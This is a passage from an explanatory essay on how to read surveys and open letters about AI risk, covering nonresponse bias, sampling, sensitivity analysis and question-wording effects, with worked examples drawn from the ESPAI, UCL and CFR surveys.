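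The organisers recruited people from a database they had compiled, through nominations by participants, through a public form for volunteers, and through professional networks. They could count invitations only for the database and the nominations, where 163 of the 826 people invited completed the survey. The other 109 panellists, 40% of the total, evidently came through the form or professional networks. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteered may be more worried than others, and that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in.

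Specialisation also complicates the ranking of risks. Between 34 and 163 panellists rated each one, so comparing two risks partly means comparing two sets of people. The five risks with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order should carry no weight. Later rounds add less than they seem to, because panellists who move towards the middle after seeing the same charts are no longer giving independent opinions.

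The study does support a narrower claim, that people in 37 countries who work on AI harms consider a long list of those harms serious and gave written reasons. It also reached policy advisers and governance specialists, who are mostly missing from conference lists. A regulator could reasonably use it to decide which risks to examine first, but not to state how many AI experts expect a catastrophe.

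For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed about AI systems that could do AI research, and 25 agreed. The team found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees.

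Twenty of the 25 people (80%) named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That percentage does not provide a usable estimate for the field, because most of them had written about the topic, presented at a related workshop or been recommended as someone who had thought about it. Field and colleagues say that their sampling was not random and that they make no claim about a consensus.

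Interviews are much better at recording reasons. When discussing whether companies would release a model that could do AI research, 12 interviewees mentioned the wish to keep an advantage over competitors, and 10 mentioned the shortage of computing power, which a company could use for its own research instead of for customers. A questionnaire with fixed options would have captured these arguments only if its designers had already thought of them.

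The interviews are also relevant to the invented example of company staff who do not publish. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Some interviewees suggested that company staff have watched progress from the inside. Others pointed out that people who already hold this view are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies have a reason to exaggerate. The comparison included only seven current company researchers and nine academics, so a few different volunteers could have changed it. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the difference in the coverage formula is zero.

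The Council on Foreign Relations had its own membership list to work from. Brandt and Segal explain in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that it emailed its individual and corporate members, along with members of a network of foreign policy institutes, between April and June 2026. It received 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Among the 232 people who described their work, 17% were in AI or computer science research and 28% in international relations or security. About 84% were based in North America.

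The headline of the shorter version, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (Brandt and Segal), doesn't specify the experts' field, although the text beneath it calls them foreign policy experts. About 73% rated themselves as familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, but only 39% said the same of technical developments in AI. Their expertise therefore supports their expectation that rules on AI will stay fragmented more than their forecast of how many countries and companies will be able to build frontier AI, which depends heavily on how the technology develops.

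That forecast also depends on the age of the membership. The share who expected the ability to stay in a few hands, 46% overall, was 61% among respondents aged 35 to 49, 53% among those aged 50 to 64, and 32% among those aged 65 and over, who were the largest group. Suppose the same people had answered in the same way, but half had been in the youngest of these three groups, 40% in the middle one and 10% in the oldest:

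0.5 × 61 + 0.4 × 53 + 0.1 × 32 = 54.9%

A majority would then have expected concentration, reversing the headline finding. Brandt and Segal state that the survey captures expert expectations and is not a representative sample. The survey is a good guide to what the American foreign policy establishment thinks about AI, which some decision-makers will need to know.

In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) wanted to hear from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, whose careers depend on how AI affects mathematics. They first surveyed graduate students in their own department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a group that a department can list completely. For the wider survey, they asked colleagues elsewhere to send a Google form to their departments, and the link also spread by word of mouth and through group chats.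 Between 17 September and 8 October 2026, 268 people from nearly 60 institutions filled in the form.

The best-known result is that 69.9% of those who answered the question said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Respondents are the best source on their own plans, but they may not represent mathematicians as a whole. Nobody knows how many people saw the form, and people who are anxious about AI have more reason to open a survey about it. Brandenberger and colleagues describe the exercise as "an informal temperature check" and warn against broad statements about what mathematicians believe.

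Despite these doubts, we know that about 186 early-career mathematicians, mostly in the United States, said their chance of staying in the profession had fallen. A university could act on that by talking to its own students, and could survey them properly at little cost because it has a list of them. A funding agency trying to forecast how many mathematicians will leave would need better evidence.

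### What an open letter can show

An open letter is the most extreme case of self-selection, because only people who agree with it can take part. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, employees of several AI companies asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One version of the page lists 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

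The signatures give a minimum count of the people willing to put their support on record. Like the letters that California's legislators cited, they don't show what share of the group agrees, because the employees who did not sign may include opponents, supporters who dislike petitions, people who feared for their jobs and people who never heard of the petition.

The floor also rises as more people sign. The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July, more than 1,200 two days later, and 1,324 by early August, when the software developer Willison wrote about it. Unlike a closed survey, a letter gains names as news of it spreads, so a rising total doesn't show that opinion is changing. Anyone who quotes the number should give the date. Outsiders also can't check who some of the signatories are. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved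 on the first day, has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories.

Dividing the signatures by the number of staff seems an obvious way to get a percentage. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) provides two headcounts: nearly 200,000 people at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and an estimated total of under 10,000 at OpenAI. Together that is about 210,000, and 1,171 signatures come to 0.6% of it. Adding the staff of Meta and Anthropic would make the percentage smaller still. But most Alphabet employees do not build frontier AI, so the choice of denominator decides the answer:

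| Denominator | Signatures as a share |
|---|---|
| All staff of Alphabet and OpenAI, about 210,000 | 0.6% |
| 15,000 people who work on frontier AI (invented) | 7.8% |
| 4,000 senior researchers and engineers (invented) | 29% |

The last row would also require every signatory to be a senior researcher or engineer. Even correct company headcounts would not be enough, because the list includes people from outside the four best-known companies, such as the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a younger company.

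With a good denominator, "at least 1,171 people" becomes "at least 7.8% of the people who work on frontier AI". The words "at least" are needed because the true share could be 8% or 80%, and the headcount sets no upper limit. Without them, the figure can mislead in either direction. The Axios article was about an earlier letter, from February 2026, that called for limits on military uses of AI. More than 160 people at Google signed it, or about 0.08% of Alphabet's staff. It would be wrong to conclude that the other 99.92% were happy with military AI.

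The weight a signature deserves depends on how risky it was to sign. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the wording of the July letter. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it. Employees of those companies risked little by signing, and some may have signed partly because their managers had. People who sign a letter criticising their employer take a bigger risk, so their signatures are stronger evidence of conviction, and a missing signature is weaker evidence of disagreement.

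A signature also shows agreement only with the letter's text. As Stan points out, the July letter asks for the means to pause or slow down later, not for anyone to do so now. In comments that some signatories added, an OpenAI researcher called for coordination to slow the race down, while the chief scientist of Thinking Machines welcomed the letter for establishing that coordination might be needed. Both are among the 1,171 signatories, so a politician who cites that total as support for an immediate slowdown is counting people who did not ask for one.

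A letter can show how widely a group supports a demand when nearly everyone signs. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and about 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. That was about 90% of employees, which left little room for a silent majority. But the figure measures willingness to sign, and private support may have been lower because colleagues could see who had not signed.

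## Checking who answered

In October 2023, AI Impacts reached 18,459 researchers with its invitation to take ESPAI, and 15,681 of them did not answer. The published percentages don't measure what those people think, and no analysis of the 2,778 replies can fully recover it. A reader can still work out how much the nonrespondents' views would have to differ from the respondents' for a conclusion to fail, and then consider whether a difference that large is likely.

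### Two formulas for nonresponse bias

Let r be the response rate, A the percentage of respondents who hold some view, and B the percentage of nonrespondents who hold it. The true figure for everyone invited is a weighted average:

true figure = r × A + (1 − r) × B

The survey reports A, so

nonresponse bias = A − true figure = (1 − r) × (A − B)

Nonresponse bias follows the same formula as coverage bias, with people who did not answer in place of people missing from the list. At a response rate of 15%, the bias is 85% of the gap between those who answered and those who did not. At 60% it would be 40% of the gap, which is the usual argument for seeking a high response rate. That argument assumes the gap stays the same as more people answer, and often it does not.

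A more general version gives each person their own probability of answering, which statisticians call a response propensity. It may depend on how busy someone is, how much they like surveys and what they think about the topic. Let p be a person's propensity, and let y be 1 if they hold the view and 0 if they do not. Someone with a 20% chance of answering turns up among the respondents twice as often as someone with a 10% chance, so the expected share among respondents is roughly mean(p × y) / mean(p). Subtracting the true share, mean(y), gives

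nonresponse bias ≈ covariance(p, y) / mean(p)

The covariance is mean(p × y) − mean(p) × mean(y). It is positive when people who hold the view are more willing to answer. It is zero when willingness is unrelated to the view, and then even a tiny response rate causes no bias. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) traces the result to a 1988 paper by Bethlehem and also describes the hardest case, in which people answer or refuse because of the opinion itself.

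Suppose a profession has 10,000 members and 30% of them worry about catastrophic risk. Worried members each have a 20% chance of answering a survey, and the others have a 12% chance. The survey team receives 600 worried replies and 840 others, and reports that 41.7% of the profession is worried, which is 11.7 points too high. Both formulas give that error. Among the 8,560 people who did not answer, 28.0% are worried, so the nonresponse rate times the gap between the two groups is 0.856 × (41.7 − 28.0) = 11.7 points. The covariance between worrying and answering is 0.06 − 0.144 × 0.30 = 0.0168, and dividing it by the response rate gives 0.0168 / 0.144 = 0.117.

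The team now tries to raise its response rate, with very different results depending on whom it persuades:

| What changes | Worried members who answer | Others who answer | Response rate | Reported share (true share 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 12% | 14.4% | 41.7% |
| Reminders double everyone's chance of answering | 40% | 24% | 28.8% | 41.7% |
| A campaign group urges worried members to take part | 40% | 12% | 20.4% | 58.8% |
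| A payment appeals mainly to the others | 20% | 20% | 20.0% | 30.0% |

Doubling the response rate doesn't change the result if the extra respondents have the same mix of views as the original ones. The last two rows have almost the same response rate, but one result is nearly twice the other.

### How well response rates predict bias

Real surveys show the same loose connection. *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013), a review by the US National Research Council, describes a 2008 meta-analysis in which Groves and Peytcheva pooled 59 studies that had measured nonresponse bias and found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and the size of its bias. One reason is that bias can vary between questions in the same survey. The same 1,440 people could give a badly skewed answer about risk and an accurate one about which programming language they use.

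The review also describes a direct test by the Pew Research Center. Pew ran one survey in its usual way, over five days, with a response rate of 25%, and a more rigorous one over a much longer period, with a rate of 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable in 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 points in the other seven. This suggests that missing the people who respond only after extra effort has little effect on the results, but it doesn't show how the half who didn't respond even to the rigorous survey would have answered.

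Large biases do occur, even at response rates far above ESPAI's. A Belgian health survey with a 61% response rate produced an estimate of poor health 19% lower than the national census, which 96.5% of people answered. Surveys of volunteering are a closer parallel. Volunteers answer surveys more readily than other people, so they probably made up a growing share of respondents as response rates fell in the United States. The estimates did not show the decline over time that researchers saw in other measures of community life. Volunteers were also more willing to answer than other people in the same demographic group, so demographic weighting could not remove this bias.

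Interest in the topic can have a similar effect. Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004), in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, start from the theory that nonresponse causes error when people consider the topic in deciding whether to take part. From this they predict that people interested in a topic will cooperate more, that a payment will shrink this difference, and that the difference will affect the survey's results. *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* (2026) notes that researchers still routinely use topic interest to explain who takes part.

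In a survey of AI professionals, the risk of nonresponse bias is greatest when the invitation reveals a contentious subject and the main question is about that subject. A survey on AI risk whose invitation names the topic has a problem even at a 40% response rate, while a survey on working hours may do well at 15% if the invitation doesn't name the topic and everyone is paid.

### ESPAI under different assumptions

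The best-known result of the 2023 round is that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The widest possible range for the true share needs no assumptions at all. If none of the people who did not answer would have given such a high figure, the share among everyone AI Impacts reached is

0.15 × 38 = 5.7%

If all of them would have, it is

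0.15 × 38 + 0.85 × 100 = 90.7%

The replies alone therefore allow anything from about 6% to 91%. The width of this range always equals the nonresponse rate, here 85 points, so every percentage in the 2023 survey has a range this wide. The range is useful mainly as a warning that 2,778 replies don't settle the matter.

A narrower range requires an assumption about who prefers to answer. Let k be the number of times more likely a worried researcher is to answer than any other researcher. Among respondents, the ratio of worried to unworried people is then k times what it is in the full group, and solving for the true share gives

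true share = A / (A + k × (1 − A))

With A = 0.38 and k = 1.5, this is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.93) = 29%. The table gives results for other values of k, and also for the 58% of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In each column, k compares the people who gave at least that column's probability with everyone else.

| k: how much likelier the worried are to answer | True share giving at least 10% | True share giving at least 5% |
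|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 48% | 67% |
| Equally likely | 38% | 58% |
| 1.5 times | 29% | 48% |
| Twice | 23% | 41% |
| Three times | 17% | 32% |

Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis. *A Case Study of Nonresponse Bias Analysis In Educational Assessment Surveys* (2021) applies a more elaborate version to school surveys, combining several assumptions about nonrespondents with their known characteristics.

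The table separates two claims that people often treat as one. "A substantial minority of these authors see at least a 10% chance of disaster" survives almost any plausible assumption, since about one in six would still do so if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer. "The typical author sees at least a 5% chance" is far more fragile. The median falls below 5% once the share giving at least 5% drops under half, and that happens when

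k > 58 / 42 ≈ 1.4

If 17% of the more worried researchers answered the survey and 13% of the rest did, nobody outside the survey would notice the difference. It would still be enough to undo the headline finding that the median researcher puts the risk at 5%.

The same division works for any majority. A reader can take the reported percentage, divide it by the remainder, and see how much keener the majority would have to be to answer for its lead to be an illusion. These are some of the majorities that Grace and colleagues report from 2023:

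| What respondents thought | Share | k needed to erase the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 70% | 2.3 |
| Good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence are more likely than bad ones | 68% | 2.1 |
| An extremely bad outcome has at least a 5% chance | 58% | 1.4 |
| The problem that advanced AI does what people ask for and not what they want is very important, or among the most important in the field | 54% | 1.2 |

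The optimistic majority in the second row is more robust than the worried majority in the third. Coverage of the survey rarely includes this.

In the UCL survey, 3.4% of the people who described their greatest worry named existential risk. If people with that worry were only half as likely as others to answer, the true share would be 6.6%, and if they were a third as likely, it would be 9.6%. Nonresponse could easily have made the UCL figure wrong by a factor of two, but it could not plausibly have hidden a majority with that worry. Most of the difference between the UCL and ESPAI results must come from differences in the questions.

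### The dispute over who took part

Critics of ESPAI have argued that too few people answered and that those who did were unrepresentative. One commenter on an online forum pointed out that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%, and argued that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk probably did not open the survey. AI Impacts replies that the median rate across 199 online surveys in a 2003 analysis was 26%, and that the same analysis predicts about 10% for invitation lists of more than 20,000 people. That is a good defence of the team's effort, but a response rate is a poor guide to bias, so neither this comparison nor the journals' threshold shows whether the survey was biased. The commenter's point about who opened the survey is the relevant one, because it concerns bias directly.

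Scientific American reports that Thomas Dietterich read the survey's questions and declined to take part, as described earlier. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, generally ignores emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people, who have fewer emails to answer or are keener to be heard. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part but later regretted it because he objected to how the survey asked about extinction, so at least some of the survey's critics are among its respondents. Refusals like Dietterich's bias the results if many people share his reasons, while nonresponse like Mitchell's does so only if busy people have different views from others.

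AI Impacts has answered the charge of bias with several kinds of evidence, and they are not equally strong.

The invitation emails described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. If people decide whether to respond based on their interest in the topic, this should reduce bias a great deal, because they cannot act on an opinion about a subject they do not know is coming. But recipients could have guessed the subject, because the emails gave the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, which had received wide press coverage. Dietterich's objection began "As in previous years", so he evidently knew what to expect. AI Impacts reports that in 2022 it varied the affiliations and logos on the invitation, using combinations that included Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and that every combination drew a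 response of 8% to 9% before reminders. Katja Grace says that this was not a careful experiment. Even a careful comparison of response rates would not have shown whether different logos attracted different kinds of people.

Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 questionnaire, 492 closed it without answering anything. AI Impacts considers this too few to matter much, and notes that visitors could see only three pages before they had to answer something, with human extinction first mentioned on the third. But if all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, including them would cut the share of respondents giving it at least 5% from 58% to 49%, which would put the median below 5%. The share giving at least 10% would fall from 38% to 32%. Many surely left because they were short of time, so the real effect must be smaller.

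About 95% of people who answered anything in 2023 reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, so sceptics did not quit in large numbers when they reached the extinction questions. Grace also argues that if many researchers had avoided the survey because of those questions, others would have quit on reaching them. This inference is weaker, since people with strong objections may never have started, and those who did start had a $50 reward as a reason to finish. The defence also doesn't extend to the 2022 survey, which produced the famous 48%, because only 73% of its respondents finished.

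**Payment.** AI Impacts offered $50, or an equivalent donation, for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. It had first tested the offer by making it to a random 5% of its list and not to another 5%, and the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate. Payment gives people with no interest in the topic a reason to answer, so it probably reduced the bias toward those who are interested. It may have had less effect on well-paid people. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, although company rules or having less time for surveys could also explain that.

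**Comparison with nonrespondents.** Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Besides the shortage of industry researchers, they found that women were 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, which supports Mitchell's guess about seniority. But highly cited respondents held views similar to everyone else's. An extremely bad outcome got at least a 5% chance from 57.8% of the full sample, 59.0% of those with at least 1,000 citations and 56.3% of those with at least 10,000. The largest difference was among people with 20 or more years in their field, at 48.0%, so a sample made up entirely of them would have lowered the figure by about 10 points. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as average. Respondents who had studied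 in Asia gave extinction or disempowerment a median chance of 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe and North America, so the lower response rate in Asia probably made the results slightly less alarming.

Few expert surveys include this much checking, and it rules out the possibility that the respondents were a highly unusual group within the field. However, the checks compare careers, and the bias depends on differences in opinion. The surveys of volunteering gave wrong results even though volunteers and non-volunteers could match on every recorded characteristic.

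**Respondents who had thought little about the subject.** AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for everyone. Somebody who can hardly remember considering a subject is unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey to promote a cause. At the other end, 10.3% said they had thought about it "a great deal". Suppose every one of them was a committed worrier who gave at least 5% and who should not have been in the sample at all. Removing them would leave

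(58 − 10.3) / (100 − 10.3) = 53%

and the median would still be at least 5%. This is AI Impacts' best evidence, and it greatly weakens the claim that activists produced the headline.

Respondents who had thought little about AI risk still chose to answer, so their answers can't show what people who refused think. Of two people with equally little interest in AI risk, one may find the topic intriguing and the other silly, and the second is more likely to delete the survey email. The uninterested respondents also can't represent someone like Dietterich, who has thought about the matter at length and rejects the survey's approach to it. The evidence counts strongly against the possibility that too many worried people answered, but only weakly against the possibility that too many sceptics declined.

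There is very little direct evidence about refusers. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts added a link where people who did not want to take part could say why. Out of tens of thousands of people invited, 12 used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. AI Impacts suggests that opinion might account for something like 10% of refusals, and that even this would have a small effect. Indeed, if 10% of nonrespondents would all have given less than 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents, the 58% would fall to 53%. If the proportion were two in 12, or 17%, it would fall to just under 50%. Twelve people are too few to tell which case is closer, because even if they were a random sample of refusers, the true proportion could be anywhere from 2% to 48%.

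Another participant in the forum discussion estimated how much people's opinions could have affected whether they answered. Demographic groups in the survey differed by a factor of about 1.5 in their readiness to answer, so this commenter took 1.5 as a plausible limit for the effect of opinions, and considered a factor of two or three very unlikely given the neutral invitation. That seems a sensible working assumption, but it relies on an analogy between demographics and opinions. A job in industry may affect whether someone answers far more than a belief about the distant future does, or far less if the belief comes with a dislike of the organisers. Applying the factor of 1.5 in both directions turns the reported 38% into a range of 29% to 48%, and leaves open whether the median author's answer is above or below 5%.

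### Following up the people who did not answer

The way to narrow that range is to find out what some of the nonrespondents think. Chasing all 15,681 of them would be hopeless, but a small random selection is enough. This is two-phase sampling, which the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed in 1946. The first phase is the ordinary survey. In the second, the team draws a random subsample of the nonrespondents and spends heavily to get answers from nearly all of them. Their average fills in the unknown B in the first formula:

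estimate = r × A + (1 − r) × (average in the follow-up subsample)

Suppose AI Impacts had drawn 400 nonrespondents at random in 2023, obtained answers from all of them, and found that 25% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The estimate for everyone it reached would be

0.15 × 38 + 0.85 × 25 = 27%

Only the draw of the 400 adds sampling error, because AI Impacts had invited everyone else already. The margin of error is

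1.96 × 0.85 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 400) = 3.6 points

The original survey's margin of error for the 38% was about half as wide, but it didn't account for the 85% who didn't respond. The new estimate has an effective sample size of only about 580, so it is as precise as a simple random sample of that many people who all answer. Precision is lost because each person in the follow-up represents 39 nonrespondents, a drawback of two-phase designs that the National Research Council lists. For a policymaker, the equivalent of 580 complete answers is much more useful than 2,778 answers with an unknown bias.

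In practice, some of the 400 would still refuse. If 280 answered, with the same 25% result, the worst-case range for the whole group would run from 21%, if none of the remaining 120 gave at least 10%, to 46%, if all of them did. That range is 25 points wide, compared with 85 without the follow-up. The method works only if the team gets answers from most of its subsample, so following up persistently with 400 people is better than making a light effort with 4,000.

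Offering more money is the obvious way to get more people to respond. A commenter on the 2023 results suggested replacing the mass mailing with a random sample of 4,000 researchers and offering them $100 each. Another objected that this would cost $400,000, which assumes that all 4,000 accept. If 30% did, the team would pay $120,000 for 1,200 responses, whereas ESPAI's 2,778 respondents at $50 each cost up to $138,900. The proportion of people who did not respond would fall from 85% to 70%, but the margin of error for a share near 50% would rise from 1.9 to 2.8 percentage points.

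Grace replied that she had already tried $100 and that, if anything, it lowered the response rate. The commenter doubted that the drop was more than chance but accepted that money might do little to persuade such well-paid people. Grace thought payment had made no large difference in 2022, but in the 2023 pilot $50 clearly did better than nothing. Whatever the payment, even a 30% response would leave a worst-case range 70 points wide. The FAQ mentions a more promising version, paying some respondents much more than $50 and measuring the effect. In the follow-up above, $500 for each of 280 answers would cost $140,000, about what AI Impacts paid out in 2023, but nobody knows whether $500 would raise the response rate when $100 did not.

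More reminders are cheaper but tend to stop helping. In 2022 they raised ESPAI's response rate from about 8% or 9% to 17%. In 2023 AI Impacts sent most people four reminders within nine days, so a researcher who was travelling could have missed them all. *Science and survey management* describes Groves and Heeringa's idea of phase capacity, which is that any one method of contact eventually stops changing the results, and the team should then switch to one that brings in different kinds of people. For AI researchers, this might mean a phone call, a note from a colleague they know, or two questions instead of a sixteen-minute form. Pressure can also make the answers worse. A 2010 study of two large American household surveys found that some kinds of data got worse as people became harder to persuade, so a reluctant researcher may type 5% just to make the emails stop.

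A team can also learn from the effort it has already made. *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (2024) sets out a method that compares people who received different requests. Imagine that 1,000 randomly chosen researchers get no offer of payment and 100 answer, 45 of whom are worried. Another 1,000 get an offer of $50 and 200 answer, 70 of them worried. Since chance alone decided who got the offer, the payment brought in about 100 extra people, and about 25 of those were worried:

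(70 − 45) / (200 − 100) = 25%

Of the unpaid volunteers, 45% were worried, compared with 25% of the people who needed $50 to answer. This suggests that people who needed still more would be even less worried, though extending the trend to everyone who refused is a further assumption. The groups are so small that chance could move the 25% by more than 15 points either way. The calculation also assumes that the money put off nobody who would have answered for nothing. ESPAI's 2023 pilot had two groups of about this size, so AI Impacts could attempt the comparison, using replies that came in before it offered payment to the unpaid group.

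A team without an experiment can look for signs of reluctance among the people who answered. In *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, Lafférs and colleagues (2026) use data from the American National Election Studies, in which respondents rated their interview on a seven-level scale. They treat a poor rating as a sign that the person came close to refusing, estimate how answers change with the rating, and extend the pattern to people who refused. For some questions, they estimate a large difference between people who answered and people who refused. An AI survey could use the number of reminders each person needed in the same way. Such methods are cheap, but they assume that someone who took part reluctantly resembles someone who never replied.

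Another suggestion from the online discussions, which would avoid the problem almost entirely, is for the organisers of a large AI conference to add two or three questions to the registration form that every attendee must complete. Nearly all would answer without being paid $50. The questions would have to be optional and recorded separately from names, or attendees might give the answers they thought the organisers or their employers wanted. The results would describe only people who attend that conference, but they would provide a nearly complete set of answers against which to check the answers of the 15% who reply to emails, which no survey of AI researchers has had so far.

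## Checking what the questions measured

Measurement error could have made the results of ESPAI's 2023 survey misleading even if all 15,681 researchers who didn't reply had done so. Survey teams have more control over measurement error than over who replies, because they write the questions and can test one version against another.

| Source of error | How it distorts answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
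| Comprehension | People read a question differently from its author | "Artificial general intelligence", which the UCL team left undefined |
| Framing | Two wordings that seem equivalent bring different things to mind | Machines doing all tasks, or all occupations |
| Order | Earlier questions influence later answers | Forecasting full automation just after naming the job that will hold out longest |
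| Answer format | The units or options steer the answer | A percentage, or odds of "1 in X" |
| Agreeing by habit | Some people tend to agree with any statement | "AGI is inevitable" |
| Employers and peers | People give the answer that those around them would approve of | Whether one's own company tests its models properly |

Experts misread questions too. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, 206 of the 2,752 people who answered questions about dates mistakenly gave probabilities that fell over time, as some respondents had in 2022. Grace and colleagues removed those answers, but this check catches only impossible replies. Answers from people who misread a question and still gave rising probabilities stayed in the results.

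Some people agree with statements by habit, which affects any question that asks whether they agree with one. In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. To find out how much of the 51% comes from habit, a team could show half its respondents the opposite statement, that AGI may never exist. If 41% of that half disagreed, support for inevitability would be 51% with one wording and 41% with the other, and anyone citing the result would need to give both figures.

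The influence of employers is harder to detect. When UCL asked for people's greatest worry, about 2% of respondents at universities and research organisations named harm to the environment, while almost nobody at companies did. The answers would look the same whether company staff know more about the energy their systems use, care less about it, or prefer not to criticise their employer in writing.

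For a sensitive factual question, a team can use randomised response. Each person privately tosses a coin, ticks "yes" on heads whatever the truth, and answers honestly on tails. A "yes" then incriminates nobody, but the team can still work out the total. If 60% tick "yes" when the question is whether their company has skipped a safety test, then

0.60 = 0.5 + 0.5 × true share, so the true share is 20%

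The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 2.5 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

### Five polls about the speed of AI

Comparing separate surveys only partly shows how wording affects answers. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

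| Poll | Date | What people judged | Too fast, slow down or stop | Right or current pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September | What AI companies should do, with "stop" and "slow down" lasting "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% | 14% |
| Economist/YouGov | October | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% | 21% |
| AP-NORC | September | Whether AI is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% | 27% |
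| Fox News | January | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% | 33% |
| CBS News/YouGov | September | What AI companies should do about the speed of research and development | 55% | 37% |

Quinnipiac and CBS both asked, about a week apart, what companies should do, and their results differed by 22 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points. Quinnipiac's wording gave people a reason to slow down and a condition for starting again, while CBS's gave them neither. YouGov conducted both the Economist and CBS polls within three weeks of each other, and their results differed by 16 points. Many people evidently think AI is advancing too quickly but don't want companies to slow it down.

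These explanations are plausible, but the polls don't prove them. The Economist and Fox polls covered registered voters and the others covered all adults, and Fox asked eight months before any of the others. Differences are even harder to explain when a survey borrows a question and changes several things at once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted one of ESPAI's extinction questions. ESPAI's median was 5%, while the median answer at Harvard before the event fell in the 40–60% range. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, the organisers added the word "unimpeded" to the question, people picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and more than two years separated the surveys. Any of these could have raised the answers, and nobody can tell by how much.

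### Splitting the sample

Random assignment removes the rival explanations. A survey team writes two versions of a question and lets a computer decide who sees which. Both groups come from the same list and answered the same invitation in the same weeks, so apart from chance they contain the same mix of people. If sceptics stayed away, they stayed away from both groups, so nonresponse largely cancels out of the comparison even though it may distort each result. The remaining check is whether the gap is larger than chance would produce:

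margin for a difference = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers. A gap larger than this margin is probably an effect of the wording. In that case, a reader shouldn't rely on either result alone, because the experiment can't show which wording is better.

Sometimes the wording of a question doesn't affect the answers. Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 people in 2023 how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Everyone read four examples of such research, and half also read a fifth, about reducing bias in AI systems. If many respondents had taken "safety" to mean only distant catastrophes, the extra example should have raised support, but the two groups' answers were almost identical. The finding that 70% want more priority for safety research therefore doesn't depend on whether the fifth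 example was included.

### All tasks, all occupations

ESPAI's largest wording effect was in its questions about automation. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2047 and the second by 2116.

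The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022, so the 69-year gap is not specific to one round. It is much smaller at the early end of the forecasts, where respondents gave a 10% chance to all tasks by 2027 and to all occupations by 2037.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The two versions differ in more than one word. Only the people forecasting tasks read an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those forecasting occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Somebody who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably choose a late date for automating all of them. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to answer each version with or without the warm-up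 questions.

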